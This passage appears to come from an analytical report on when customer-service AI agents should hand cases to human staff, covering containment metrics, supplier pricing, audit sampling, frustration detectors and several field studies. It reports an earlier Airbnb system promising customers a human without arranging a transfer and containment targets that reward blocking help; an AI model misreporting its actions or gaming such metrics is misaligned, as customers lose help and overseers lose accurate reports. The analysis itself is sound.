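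An agency that counts only its own costs will therefore set its threshold too high. If a wrong answer leads a caller to miss a $900 payment, and the agency counts that loss as its own, the invented company's threshold falls from 20% to about 6%, and many more calls would go to people.

The agency may be unable to act on that result, because a legislature usually sets its budget and the escalation rate has to fit the number of staff it can hire. Waiting times, which the public often uses to judge a phone line, can then mislead in the same way as containment. If the agency measures only the wait for a person, it leaves out callers who hang up on the bot, so the average wait gets shorter when the bot becomes harder to get past.

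### What a containment target rewards

Containment is popular because software can automatically count the cases that never reach staff. The software does not record whether those customers got what they wanted, so the rate rises whenever fewer people get through, whatever the reason.

Suppose the online shop from the first section, which gets 1,000 contacts a week, moves the button for reaching a person to the bottom of a help page. Escalations fall from 300 to 200. Of the 100 customers who no longer reach staff, 10 solve their problem with the software and 90 give up.

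| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Solved by the automated agent | 550 | 560 |
| Passed to staff | 300 | 200 |
| Gave up | 150 | 240 |
| Containment rate | 70% | 80% |
| Solved by software or staff | 790 | 720 |

The last row again assumes that staff solve 80% of the cases they receive. Moving a button raised containment by ten percentage points, which would have earned a manager a containment bonus even though the shop solved 70 fewer problems.

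Repeat contacts inflate the containment rate further, because each attempt counts separately. Suppose a customer tries the chatbot on Monday and again on Tuesday, gives up both times, and reaches a person on Wednesday. The company records three contacts, two of them contained, so the containment rate for this customer is 67%, although the chatbot solved nothing. If it had handed over the case on Monday, the rate would have been 0%.

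The trade body CX Foundation (2026) similarly warns in its account of Klarna that customers' experiences suffer when containment and deflection become the strategy. A company can still use the measure to estimate how many staff it needs next week, since the people who gave up will not be in the queue unless they try again. But it cannot use the measure to judge whether its escalation rate is right.

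Complaints fill only part of this gap. They reveal problems that the company did not think to measure, and Klarna classifies each complaint by cause to look for recurring faults, according to its annual report. But complaining takes effort, and a customer who gave up on the chatbot may not bother to complain either. A customer who believed a wrong answer may not know there is anything to complain about. A company that waits for complaints before it changes its escalation rate will correct the failures that annoy customers sooner than those that cost them money without their noticing.

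### Paying a supplier for each resolution

Companies often buy an automated agent from a supplier, and the contract can affect how many cases reach staff. Under per-resolution pricing, the supplier earns a fee only when its software resolves a case, not when it hands the case to staff. This appeals to buyers, who don't want to pay for failed conversations, and gives the supplier a reason to improve the software. But if the contract treats a case as resolved when the customer leaves without asking for more help, the supplier also earns its fee from some customers who gave up or believed a wrong answer.

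Suppose the fee is $1, each attempt costs the supplier 20 cents, and the software has a 60% risk of getting a certain refund wrong. Half of the customers who receive a wrong answer leave without objecting. The supplier has a 70% chance of earning its fee, because 40% of answers are right and another 30% are wrong but unchallenged. It makes an average of 50 cents by attempting the case and nothing by escalating it. The attempt costs the company an average of $24 in errors and 70 cents in fees, while having an employee handle the case costs $8. If the supplier controls the threshold, it profits from an attempt that costs the company about $17 more than escalating would.

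Other ways of paying also have problems. A supplier paid per conversation earns the same whether or not the customer gets an answer, and earns a second fee if the customer has to come back. A flat subscription, or a training fee like BlackBeltHelp's, removes the reward for keeping cases from human staff, but the supplier then gains nothing from solving an additional case until the contract comes up for renewal.

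Deductions for errors can bring the supplier's escalation threshold closer to the company's. If the invented company pays $1 for each correct answer and deducts $3 for each wrong one, an attempt with a 20% risk of error earns the supplier an average of 80 cents in fees, loses it 60 cents in deductions and costs it 20 cents to run. The supplier therefore breaks even at the company's 20% threshold and loses money on riskier cases. The $3 deduction is enough only if the company finds every error. If the company reviews a random tenth of the answers and pays $1 for each of the rest, it has to deduct $39 for each error it finds to have the same effect, which is almost the full cost of the error.

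A supplier might refuse such terms or raise its price to cover them. The company could instead keep control of the threshold and pay the supplier the same fee for a justified handover as for a solved case. It would then need a way to check which handovers were justified without relying on the supplier's own count. A company that builds its own software has less of a conflict of interest, but a development team with a containment target may behave much like a supplier paid per resolution.

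### How to check the rate

Repeat contacts are the easiest place to start. The company should count people and problems, not chats, and connect a Monday chat with a Wednesday phone call about the same bill. The time limit for counting a repeat contact has to suit the product. If refunds take ten days to arrive, most customers with a missing refund will return after a seven-day limit has passed. Comparing automated and staffed cases of the same type also helps, as the Alibaba experiment did with its retrial rate. Staff usually receive the harder problems, so an overall comparison would make the software look better than it is.

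A low repeat rate is reassuring only if dissatisfied customers tend to contact the company again, and some leave instead. Surveys such as Klarna's can identify some of these customers, although those who abandoned a chat are probably less likely to answer.

The company should also count missed and needless escalations separately. A missed escalation is a case that should have gone to a person but did not, and a needless escalation is one the software could have handled. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 cases and find the following.

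| | Needed a person | Did not need a person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 210 | 90 | 300 |
| Not escalated | 70 | 630 | 700 |
| Total | 280 | 720 | 1,000 |

The escalation rate is 30%, close to the ideal rate of 28%, but 160 cases went to the wrong place. The software failed to escalate a quarter of the cases that needed a person, and nearly a third of its handovers were needless. A manager who compared only the two rates would miss these errors. Raising or lowering the threshold would reduce one kind of mistake and increase the other, so reducing both requires software that is better at identifying which cases need a person.

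Needless and missed escalations also differ in cost. At the invented company, the 90 needless escalations cost $540 in staff time. The 70 missed ones cost $2,800 if they all end in a wrong answer.

Needless escalations are relatively easy to find, because an employee sees each one and can mark it. The software can also draft, but not send, an answer to every case it escalates. If the drafts for one type of case usually match what employees decide, the company is escalating too many cases of that type.

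Missed escalations are harder to find because nobody was looking at those cases when they closed. The company has to have experienced staff read a random sample of closed cases, including abandoned ones. Cases that customers complained about are useful for finding faults, but they can't show how common the faults are.

If reviewers read 300 randomly chosen cases and find no serious errors, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate of serious errors is below about 1%. The true rate could still be above zero, since the sample may have missed the bad cases by luck. If the true rate is r, the chance that all 300 cases are free of serious errors is (1 − r)³⁰⁰. That chance is about 4.9% when r is 1%, and smaller when r is higher.

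When a sample contains no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases. A clean sample of 100 gives a limit of about 3%, and lowering the limit to 0.1% takes a clean sample of 3,000. If reviewers find one serious error in 300 cases, the limit rises from about 1% to about 1.6%.

A 1% limit on serious errors may be too high. At 6,000 calls a day, the volume that Observe.AI reported for its system, it would allow up to 60 serious errors daily. An audit can also miss such errors entirely. Software that made them in 0.7% of cases, the rate per conversation segment in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, would have about a 12% chance of passing a 300-case audit with none found.

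The calculation depends on how the company runs the audit:

- Reviewers have to recognise errors. If they notice only 80% of the serious ones, a clean sample of 300 supports a limit of about 1.25%, not 1%.
- Rare cases need their own sample. If 1% of customers report fraud, a general sample of 300 will include only about three of them, which is too few to show whether the software handles fraud reports safely.
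- A result applies to the version of the software that produced the cases. A company can build up a sample by reading 75 cases a week for four weeks, but it should start again after a major change to the model, the procedures or the products.

Reviewers need fewer cases to estimate how often a common mistake happens than a rare one. If they find that 30 in a sample of 300 closed cases should have gone to a person, the share of all closed cases with a missed escalation is probably between 7% and 13%, which is precise enough to justify a change.

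To decide how far to move the threshold, the company should look at the cases closest to it. Suppose the software sends answers itself when it estimates the risk of error at 20% or less, and reviewers sample the answers it rated between 15% and 20%. If 35% of these were wrong, the software is underestimating its risk and the company should lower the threshold. If only 5% were wrong, the software is probably escalating too much. The company can't rely on the average error rate across all cases, because thousands of easy cases may keep it low even when many answers near the threshold are wrong.

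Software can help by reading every closed case, which staff could never do. *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) tested a method that turns a written policy into a program of narrow questions for small language models, with ordinary code to combine the answers. One of its four tests was a true-or-false judgement about escalation in 371 dialogues, where the relevant evidence was spread over several turns. A rule such as "transfer after the third failed attempt" requires this kind of judgement, because no single message can show that it was broken. The method had the highest average accuracy across the tasks and models tested. Its verdicts were also much more stable than those of large reasoning models, which often gave a different verdict when they judged the same case again.

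A company could use a checker like this to pick out suspicious cases for staff to read. The company would still need the random sample, because reviewing only the flagged cases would never reveal the errors the checker missed.

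## Choosing the signals that trigger a handover, and how early they fire

A company's triggers determine which cases reach staff and how early. Even if the company escalates a sensible share of its cases, it can choose the wrong ones or hand them over after the customer has lost patience.

*Time to Transfer* (2020) treated handover as a prediction problem for ordinary chatbots. Software would follow each conversation, predict when the chatbot was about to fail or the customer was turning negative, and pass the chat to a person. Companies now combine these two signals with customers' requests, fixed rules and the judgement of staff who watch the conversations.

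### What each trigger detects and misses

| Trigger | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's request | A wish to speak to a person | Customers who give up or believe a wrong answer |
| Fixed rule | Cases the company identified in advance | Cases nobody foresaw |
| Detected limit of the software | Missing data, failed tools, questions outside the procedures | Wrong answers given with high confidence |
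| Detected frustration | Angry wording and, in better systems, repetition | Dissatisfied customers who stay polite |
| Judgement of a watching person | Early signs of many kinds of trouble | Chats that nobody is watching closely |

Yarullin (2025), in *To escalate, or not to escalate, that is the question*, reports that most escalations from Fin, an automated agent sold by the software company Intercom, now start with customers asking for a person in their own words rather than pressing the "talk to a person" button. Fin therefore has to interpret the request. According to Intercom's *Manage Fin AI Agent's escalation guidance and rules*, Fin transfers customers who clearly ask for a person, but only offers a transfer to those who type a single word such as "agent" or ask for a person as soon as Fin has introduced itself.

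Fixed rules can trigger a handover before the software answers. A company using Fin can send staff every order above a certain value, or every report of a software bug. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Airbnb's automated agent, which passes identity checks and safety problems to staff whatever the main model decides. But a safety rule works only if the software recognises that a message concerns safety. Airbnb set its safety detector to catch as many of these messages as possible and accepted more false alarms.

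A missing record or a failed tool is easier to detect than a wrong answer. If the company lets the model decide when to escalate, the choice of model also matters. *Act or Escalate?* found that the implicit escalation thresholds of GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini differed by 38 percentage points, and those of two sizes of Qwen3.5 by 25 points. A company that upgrades its model could therefore change its escalation rate without changing its rules. In the same tests, which used simple yes-or-no predictions, models made nearly optimal decisions when they reasoned at length and the instructions stated the costs of errors and reviews.

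Staff who watch a chat can notice things that no rule covers, but they can't watch many chats closely. As a compromise, Intercom's Fin can draft a reply and hold it until an employee answers a question or approves the draft. The company using Fin chooses how low Fin's confidence must be before it asks for help, and what happens if nobody responds in time. One option is to send the draft anyway. That would be a poor choice for risky cases, because the customer would receive the answer that the company wanted a person to check.

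### Why frustration is hard to detect

Frustrated customers seldom use words that a keyword list would catch. In *Stupid robot, I want to speak to a human!*, Hernandez Caralt, Sekulić and colleagues (2024) tested several frustration detectors on 555 real conversations with a system that books appointments and directs people to the right department. Three experts judged roughly a third of the customers to be frustrated.

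| Detector | Alerts that were right | Frustrated customers found |
|---|---|---|
| List of insults, swearing and negative words | 100% | 1% |
| Sentiment model reading the last message | 51% | 58% |
| Classifier using features of the dialogue | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-4o reading the whole conversation | 74% | 96% |

The word list, which was the detector the company actually used, missed nearly every frustrated customer because customers wrote or spoke only about three words at a time, and many showed their frustration by repeating a request. The sentiment models did not count repetition as a sign of trouble, and the software's own apologies caused errors in their results. All the detectors except the word list raised false alarms in long negotiations over appointment times, where a customer may say "no" five times without being annoyed. The experts agreed only moderately about who was frustrated.

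Other customers are dissatisfied but don't sound it. Potteiger (2026), in *What sentiment analysis can't see*, used GPT-5.4 to label the customer's tone in 70,450 support chats at an online fundraising platform. Customers had rated 3,911 of these chats, and 9% of the ratings were 3 or lower out of 5. The model labelled the tone negative in only 30% of the chats with low ratings, and 71% of the rated chats it labelled negative had received a 4 or a 5. When it estimated satisfaction instead of tone, 51% of the rated chats it flagged had low ratings, but it still found only 31% of the low ratings. One customer wrote a few civil messages about a refund that would not go through, thanked the support agent and then gave the lowest rating. Potteiger's employer sells this kind of labelling, so the low detection rate is the more believable part of the result.

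GPT-4o's 96% and GPT-5.4's 30% are compatible because the two studies used different standards. Hernandez Caralt and colleagues tested whether a model could find the frustration that experts saw in a conversation, whereas Potteiger compared the model's verdicts with the customers' own. Much of what customers feel never appears in the text, so a better model can close only part of the gap between its verdicts and theirs. Both studies also gave the models finished conversations, but a live monitor has to decide while the conversation is still incomplete.

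The bank NatWest had a similar difficulty when it tested an agent that routes fraud reports to the right team. In *Helping Customers in Distress*, automated and human reviewers agreed on frustration and empathy only about 60% of the time, compared with 79% to 92% for qualities such as factual accuracy. Two people answering a yes-or-no question at random would agree half the time. The agent's high scores for detecting when to hand over came from tests that used set trigger phrases, which are probably easier to recognise than what a distressed customer would write.

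### The Alibaba experiment

Alibaba ran the most informative test of these triggers in August 2024 on Taobao, its main online marketplace. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* reports the test, which covered 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats. Alibaba randomly chose 302 workers to supervise an automated agent from 15 to 31 August, while the other 345 kept handling every chat themselves. The researchers compared how each group's results changed between the first and second halves of the month.

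Only 5.8% of the chats were eligible for the automated agent. These were about standard questions it could answer by following Alibaba's written procedures. Workers in the supervising group watched their eligible chats through a separate screen while answering all their other customers. Workers in the study typically had about three chats open at once.

Two algorithms monitored the automated agent's chats. The intent monitor escalated a chat when the customer's question moved beyond what the software could do. The sentiment monitor escalated it when the customer sounded frustrated or began to doubt whoever was answering. Workers could also take over without an alert. After any takeover, the worker finished the chat.

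| Change in the supervising group | Eligible chats | Chats left to staff | All chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 15% shorter | 2% shorter | 3% shorter |
| Repeat-contact rate within seven days | +2.3 points † | +0.2 points † | +0.3 points † |
| Customer rating out of 5 | −0.41 | +0.09 | +0.06 † |

† Not statistically significant.

The automated agent saved time on eligible chats, but customers liked those chats less. Its effect on whether problems were solved is uncertain. When the researchers repeated the analysis by hour instead of by day, they found a statistically significant 2.5-point increase in the repeat-contact rate on eligible chats.

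The chats left to staff improved slightly, although the software played no part in them. The gain was only 0.09 points per chat, but these chats outnumbered eligible ones 16 to 1, so it outweighed the loss on eligible chats in the overall average. Workers in the supervising group switched away from these customers less often and spent six seconds less per chat on other things. The paper concludes that the software had freed some of their attention. Pay may also have contributed. The paper mentions a quality bonus for chats left to staff but describes pay for eligible chats as depending on volume alone, so supervising workers had a financial reason to concentrate on the customers whose satisfaction affected the bonus.

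### Results by type of escalation

Staff took over in 65% of the supervised chats. To compare the triggers, the researchers matched each of 11,069 supervised chats with a similar chat that a worker in the other group had handled alone. They measured duration in logarithms and read the coefficients directly as percentages, which is inaccurate for large effects. A coefficient of 0.408 means that a chat took e^0.408, or 1.50, times as long, so it was about 50% longer, not 41%. The table uses converted figures.

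| Type of escalation | Share of chats | Duration | Repeat-contact rate | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical (intent monitor) | 44.1% | 21% longer | +0.4 points † | −0.01 † |
| Emotional (sentiment monitor) | 8.6% | 50% longer | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Started by staff | 12.3% | 10% longer | −3.2 points † | −0.52 |
| None | 35.0% | 48% shorter | −0.6 points † | −0.86 |

† Not statistically significant at the 5% level.

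Staff could recover chats after a technical failure. These chats took longer, but customers rated them about the same as chats handled by a person from the start and were no more likely to return, so contact with the software did not by itself spoil the experience.

Alibaba could probably have avoided many technical escalations with a fixed rule that sent after-sales questions directly to staff. In the matched sample, the software finished only about 8% of after-sales chats without help, compared with about 46% of payment chats, so the rule would have spared most after-sales customers a failed first attempt. This assumes that Alibaba could recognise the category at the start of the chat, and some customers may have moved on to an after-sales question later.

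Emotional escalations had the worst results, but ratings fell almost as much in chats where nobody took over, and the difference is well within the margin of error. The paper attributes the low ratings of unescalated chats to the software's style of communication, but the sentiment monitor may also have missed dissatisfied customers who stayed polite, as the detectors in Potteiger's study did. The repeat-contact rate distinguishes emotional escalations more clearly. It rose by six points, which suggests that more of these customers left without a solution.

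### Whether late takeover is to blame

The sentiment monitor usually reacted late in a chat, after negative feeling had built up, whereas the intent monitor and the staff watching the chats acted much earlier. The paper argues that people put in less effort when they take over this late. Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu, one of the researchers, explains in Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle* that workers try less because they know how hard it is to turn an angry customer around. Psychologists call this learned helplessness, passivity that comes from believing one's actions make no difference.

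The researchers tested the idea by measuring what workers did after taking over. A language model also scored the content of their messages, and its scores closely matched those of human reviewers.

| After the takeover | Technical | Emotional | Started by staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages from the worker | 10.0 | 8.9 | 9.9 |
| Rounds of conversation with the worker | 5.5 | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| Worker's share of all rounds in the chat | 65% | 43% | 60% |
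| Average delay before a reply | 20.0 seconds | 21.0 seconds | 18.7 seconds |
| Chats in which the worker was proactive | 58% | 44% | 57% |

The largest gap is in the worker's share of the chat, but it is weak evidence of a difference in effort. Judging by the averages, the software had completed nearly seven rounds before an emotional takeover, compared with about three before a technical one. If workers had put the same 5.5 rounds into emotional escalations as into technical ones, their share would still have been only about 45%. Late takeover therefore accounts for nearly the whole gap, and the number of rounds workers handled hardly differed.

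The differences in rounds and reply times between technical and emotional escalations could also be due to chance, since their margins of error overlap. Other measures give stronger evidence that workers put less effort into emotional escalations. Workers sent about 11% fewer messages in these chats, asked fewer useful questions, offered weaker solutions and took the initiative less often, though they showed about as much empathy as in the other chats.

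Even these differences could have other explanations. A worker may ask fewer questions because the customer has already answered them, and may offer a weak solution because company policy allows no better one. The experiment did not measure whether workers thought the chats were hopeless, or test whether one fewer message per chat could account for a six-point rise in repeat contacts.

A more serious problem is that Alibaba randomised only the workers, not which chats became emotional or when a person took over. The researchers matched chats on the customer's first message, the type of problem, and the histories of the customer and the worker, but they could not match on what happened later in the chat.

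Suppose two customers open with the same polite question about a missing refund. The first is chatting with the automated agent, learns that the shop has refused the refund, and becomes angry enough to set off the sentiment monitor. The second is talking to a person and learns that the money will arrive tomorrow. The matching would treat these chats as equivalent, so anyone relying on the comparison would attribute the first customer's low rating to the software or the late takeover, when the refusal caused it. A person who had handled that chat from the start might have received the same rating.

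The better results for escalations started by staff have the same weakness, because workers chose which chats to take over and may have preferred those they thought they could save. Alibaba's records also don't show which of these takeovers were for technical reasons and which were for emotional ones. The lower repeat-contact rate is therefore weak evidence that acting early helps, especially as the difference narrowly misses statistical significance.

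The automated agent also dates from 2024. Current models are far more capable and would probably reach their technical limits less often, so the 44% is a poor guide to what a company would see today. Angry customers may make up a larger share of the remaining escalations, because a better model still cannot grant a refund that the policy forbids.

### Raising the alarm earlier

If anger is a late signal, a company could look for earlier signs. *When Evidence is Sparse* (Baidya, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examined how soon such signs appear. Three language models read customer-support dialogues that had ended in failure, usually because the problem remained unsolved, and rated how relevant each turn was to the outcome. They rated fewer than 5% of turns highly relevant, and the first of these came on average 73% of the way through, or around the eleventh turn in a dialogue of 15.

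The same researchers trained a small monitor that estimates the risk of failure after every turn. An operator can set it to alert early or to wait for more evidence. At its most accurate setting, it classified 87% of the support dialogues correctly, about the same as a frontier model asked to make the same judgement. It also cost less than a thousandth as much per check, so a company could afford to run it on every message. However, the test used recorded dialogues in which nobody took over, so it can't show whether an earlier takeover would have changed the outcome.

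That effect matters because early alerts are wrong more often. At the invented company from the earlier sections, staff time costs $6 per case and a failure costs $40. Out of 1,000 chats, a late monitor sends 100 to staff. Of these, 70 are going wrong, and staff rescue 20% of them, or 14. An early monitor sends 240 chats, of which 60 are going wrong, and staff rescue 60% of those, or 36. The early monitor costs $840 more in staff time and saves 22 more customers. That is about $38 per additional customer, just under the $40 cost of a failure, so the early monitor is barely worthwhile. If early takeover rescued only half of the 60, each additional customer saved would cost more than $52, and the company should keep the late monitor.

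Software can detect some early signs without judging anyone's mood. Fin offers a person when a customer has repeated the same thing across three turns, and a company can instruct it to do so after two. Another, older sign is a failed attempt to understand the customer. *Effects of Voice-Based Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Customer Service* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) examines a large telecoms company that replaced its keypad menus with a system that understood speech. Callers complained less after the change, and any increase in their demand for staff was temporary. But when the system failed to recognise what callers said, they were more likely to want a person and to complain. A phone system can count failed recognitions as they happen, so it can hand over the call before the caller gets angry.

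Not every supplier agrees that earlier is better. Intercom says that its automated agent, Fin, may try to solve an angry customer's problem before offering a person, because escalating too early makes Fin less effective. It also warns that most customers accept an offer of a person even when Fin could have helped them. Intercom has a financial interest in this advice, since it bills for resolutions and a chat that an employee takes over doesn't count as one. The advice may still be right for customers whose problem Fin can solve in the next message, but the Alibaba results are a reason to limit Fin to one attempt before it offers a person.

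Airbnb's experience suggests that some offers of a person have little effect on how many cases are handed over. Its earlier system used a single model to choose what to do and to write the reply, so it could promise a customer help from a person without arranging a transfer. The new system decides separately whether to escalate, and the model that writes the reply can't change that decision. Zhao and colleagues compared the two systems in a live test in March 2026. Replies that offered a person fell from 9.6% to 2.5% of turns, and replies that transferred a customer who had asked for a person fell from 5.6% to 3.1%. Yet the rate of actual handovers barely changed, from 8.6% to 8.2%.

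Most of the offers that disappeared had apparently not been sending additional customers to staff. But the test had only about 1,300 customers in each group, so the true handover rate could have risen or fallen by a couple of points. Airbnb also changed its models' instructions and training at the same time. A company that wants to track escalation should count completed handovers, because the number of replies that mention a person can fall by more than half while the work reaching staff stays the same.

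Intercom has tested a new trigger on live customers too. Yarullin describes a small model, trained on 4 million examples, that decides after each message whether to transfer the customer, offer a person or let Fin continue. In a randomised comparison with the previous detector, the resolution rate rose by an amount Yarullin does not give, and each decision took half a second less. The model is more than 98% accurate on the nine-tenths of cases it handles. That is less impressive than it sounds, because if only 4% of messages call for a transfer or an offer, software that always let Fin continue would be 96% accurate. The model's record of why each escalation happened may be more useful, since a company can use it to compare the results of its triggers, as Alibaba did.

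None of these live tests randomly varied how early a person took over, but a large company could. Each time its monitor detected a mild sign of trouble, the software would randomly either hand over the chat immediately or keep handling it until a stronger sign appeared. The two groups would be alike up to that moment, which the matching in the Alibaba study could not ensure. The company would then compare repeat contacts for every chat in both groups, including those in which the customer never became angry. With a repeat-contact rate near Taobao's 43%, it would need roughly 10,000 chats in each group to reliably detect a difference of two percentage points.

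## Giving customers a route to a person and passing on the case

By the time a case reaches staff, the customer has usually explained the problem once and may then have to queue and explain it again. How much this annoys them depends on when the company lets customers reach a person and on what the employee knows when the conversation starts.

### Open and gated routes

A company can give customers a way to reach staff from the start, or only after the software has tried to solve the problem. Offering it from the start lets people skip software they distrust or know can't help them. Making people try the software first keeps easy cases out of the queue for staff, but customers with harder problems have to sit through a failed attempt.

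Suppose 1,000 customers contact a company in a week and its software can solve 60% of their problems. With a gated route, all of them try the software and 400 go on to staff. With an open route, 300 might go straight to staff. The other 700 try the software, which fails 280 of them, so staff receive 580 cases. The software could have solved the extra 180 cases, which cost $1,080 a week at $6 each. Customers who give up during the failed attempt make the gated route look even cheaper and also inflate the containment rate.

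Gartner surveyed 3,566 consumers and business customers in February and March 2026, and 87% called it essential for companies that use generative AI to offer access to a person. Respondents didn't have to accept a longer queue or a higher price in return, so the result can't show how many would use that access.

Gartner asked customers who were unwilling to use AI what might change their minds, and the most common answer was being able to switch to a person (Davison, 2026, *If GenAI provides support, customers want access to a human*). If they meant it, a visible option to reach a person would persuade some of them to try the software first.

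Forcing customers to use the software may also make them less willing to use it later. Gartner's Eric Keller advises companies not to make generative AI a mandatory first step for every issue, because customers are less likely to use the tool again after several failed attempts. In September, Gartner (2026) reported that only 27% of customers would try a chatbot again after a bad experience. A company can make the rest return to the chatbot by requiring them to use it before they can reach a person, but many will probably ask for a person in their first message.

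### Why customers avoid a chatbot that may only pass them on

Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025), in *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, asked 400 people about a recent contact with customer service. Nearly four in five chatbot users had waited less than a minute, compared with a quarter to a third of those who dealt with staff. But chatbots had solved 34% to 42% of the problems, compared with 79% to 87% for staff.

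The researchers then ran experiments to see how people weigh speed against the risk of a transfer. Participants chose between two channels 33 times and had to sit through three of their choices in real time, so choosing a slow channel could mean a longer wait. In one channel, they queued for a person who always solved the problem. In the other, a chatbot answered immediately but sometimes failed, and they then had to queue for a person.

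If each stage takes 20 seconds, the staffed channel takes 40 seconds. A chatbot that succeeds half the time also averages 40 seconds (20 + 0.5 × 40). One that succeeds 75% of the time averages 30 seconds, so anyone who cared only about time would choose it. But when the chatbot channel was faster on average, the share of participants who chose it was 10 to 70 percentage points lower than time alone would predict.

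Most of the reluctance came from the two-stage process. In one version of the experiment, Kagan and colleagues removed all mention of chatbots and made the two-stage channel predictable, so that participants always went through both stages and knew how long they would take. People still chose it only about 4.4 times out of 11, although minimising their time would have meant choosing it 5.5 times. Uncertainty about the transfer reduced the number further. Describing the first stage as a chatbot had a detectable effect only when the waits were twice as long. When the two channels differed only in their label, participants split almost evenly between the chatbot and the person.

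Kagan and colleagues call this gatekeeper aversion. Making the chatbot friendlier would probably do little to reduce it, because people dislike the prospect of being passed on. Participants did not have to explain a real problem twice, so a transfer that makes customers repeat themselves may put them off more than the experiment suggests.

A second experiment tested two remedies. Showing the average total time for each channel raised chatbot use by up to 20 points when waits were long, but had little effect when they were short. Having the chatbot say when it had no solution, instead of always proposing one, raised use by five to ten points, but only when waits were short.

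The researchers used these results to model a call centre's staffing costs. The most effective single change was to give customers the chatbot had not helped a 10% shorter wait than those who had gone straight to staff. More people then tried the chatbot first, and those it helped never joined the queue. At best, this cut staffing costs by 11.5% to 14.7%, depending on how often the chatbot succeeded, and the study's measures could save up to 19.7%. The savings were largest at moderate waiting times, because most people go to staff when the queue is short, whatever the company does, and most already try the chatbot when it is very long.

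These savings depend on preferences measured with waits of a minute or two, and a customer with a missing salary payment may behave differently. The model also held the average wait constant, so people who went straight to staff waited longer. Some of them may be unable to use a chatbot, and a company that adopts this kind of priority should exempt those customers. Still, planning as if customers cared only about time would be a mistake. *Why Are Customers Averse to Service Chatbots?*, the journal version of the paper, gives an example in which a company fails to anticipate customers' reluctance to use chatbots, so it invests and hires badly and pays more.

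### Whether a person can undo a bad start

The cleanest test comes from debt collection. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied a Chinese online lender that used both staff and automated callers to press late borrowers for payment. The lender took a random sample of borrowers who had fallen behind for the second time. Automated callers handled half of them until the fifth day after the due date, and staff took over on the sixth. Staff called the other half throughout. The lender fixed the takeover date in advance, so unlike in the Alibaba experiment, the timing didn't depend on how the earlier calls had gone.

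| Day after the due date | Who called the first group | Shortfall in repayments, as a share of the overdue amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Automated callers | 9 points |
| 5 | Automated callers | 12 points |
| 10 | Staff | 2 points |
| 30 | Staff | 0.8 points |
| 360 | Staff | 0.7 points |

Staff made up most of the shortfall within days, but never all of it. The lender's average late borrower owed 1,128 yuan, and 0.7% of that is about 8 yuan, or a little over a dollar. Later payments were also affected. Among borrowers called only by staff, 60% missed their next monthly payment. The rate was 2.3 percentage points higher among those first called by an automated caller, and a year later they were still 1.3 points more likely to miss a payment.

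Choi and colleagues suspect that automated contact does damage that other weak starts don't. They compared it with first calls made at the weekend and first calls made by inexperienced employees, and in both cases the shortfall soon disappeared. But the first-day shortfalls in those cases were much smaller, at 1.5 and 1.1 points. The paper acknowledges that a person as ineffective as the software might have done the same lasting harm.

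The automated callers were less effective than staff. When borrowers answered, the software was 21 percentage points less likely to get a promise to pay, and borrowers were less likely to keep the promises they made to it. Staff also called more often, which explains part of the overall gap. The software dates from 2021 and 2022, followed a script and had an obviously synthetic voice, so current systems might do better. A borrower avoiding a lender also has little in common with a customer who wants a refund and hopes the conversation will succeed.

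Judging staff only by what happens after they take over from the software can be misleading, as the lender's upgrades show. After one upgrade, the software collected 3 points more by the fifth day, but staff collected 3 points less on the sixth because the borrowers who were easiest to persuade had already paid. The total hardly changed, yet a manager who looked only at the sixth day would have concluded that the staff had got worse.

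Customers may also be slow to believe that a person has taken over from a chatbot that failed them. Zhang and Narayandas (2025), in *Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats*, studied a company that delivers meals by subscription. Over a year, the company gave its chat staff software that suggested replies, starting on different dates for different employees. The data covered 138 employees and 256,934 chats. With the suggestions, staff replied 22% faster and customers' messages were more positive by the end of the chat.

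Fast replies backfired, however, when a chatbot had already failed the customer. *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, a summary of the research from Harvard Business School's AI Institute, reports that customers who received very fast replies suspected they were still talking to a bot, and that slower replies helped restore their trust. This finding is less secure than the main result because the company randomised access to the suggestions, not the length of the delay. Slowing staff down on purpose would also lengthen the queue. Zhang and Narayandas mention the alternative of telling customers that a person is answering and that the software only suggests wording.

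Staff also behaved differently after a chatbot failure, using slightly fewer of the software's suggestions. This may be because they trusted the software less or because they thought the customer would, but the data don't show which.

A person can do little when the cause of the problem lies outside the conversation. Customers who complained repeatedly, often about recurring delivery failures, ended their chats hardly any happier when staff had AI help, because better messages did not fix the deliveries. Alibaba's staff likewise rescued chats that had gone wrong for technical reasons much more often than chats with angry customers. Together, the studies suggest that a person can repair most of the damage if the only trouble was that the software could not handle the case, and the employee has the power to solve the problem.

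### What the handover should carry

An employee who takes over a case needs to know what the customer asked for, what the automated agent tried, what it changed, and why it stopped. In the earlier example of the cracked kettle, if the agent had emailed the customer a returns label before escalating the case, the employee would need to know that.

| What to pass on | In the kettle case | What can go wrong without it |
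|---|---|---|
| The request | The kettle arrived cracked and she wants her £40 back | She has to explain again, or the employee offers a replacement |
| What the software tried | It found no order under her email address, then found one by order number | The employee repeats the failed search |
| What it changed | It sent a returns label but paid no refund | She gets a second label, or the employee assumes she has her money |
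| Why it stopped | She bought the kettle 34 days ago and the limit is 30, but the courier was a week late and the policy has no rule for that | The employee sees "over 30 days" and refuses |

A handover can easily omit the agent's reason for stopping, because the transcript may not contain it. The employee's next step depends on that reason. If a lookup failed, the employee can try it again, but if the policy doesn't cover the case, someone has to make a decision.

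*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes a standard format for such records. The draft distinguishes a deliberate decision not to act from a timeout, a failure or an answer given with low confidence. It also covers what staff do after the handover. In one example, an automated agent drafts a reply to a refund request and proposes a credit above its limit. A reviewer changes the amount and notes that this is a goodwill adjustment. The record keeps the edit and the reason, so an auditor can reconstruct the decision weeks later. Shahid, Suttie and Black work for Brightbeam AI, a company that has published working software for the format, but a specification can't show whether customers get better service.

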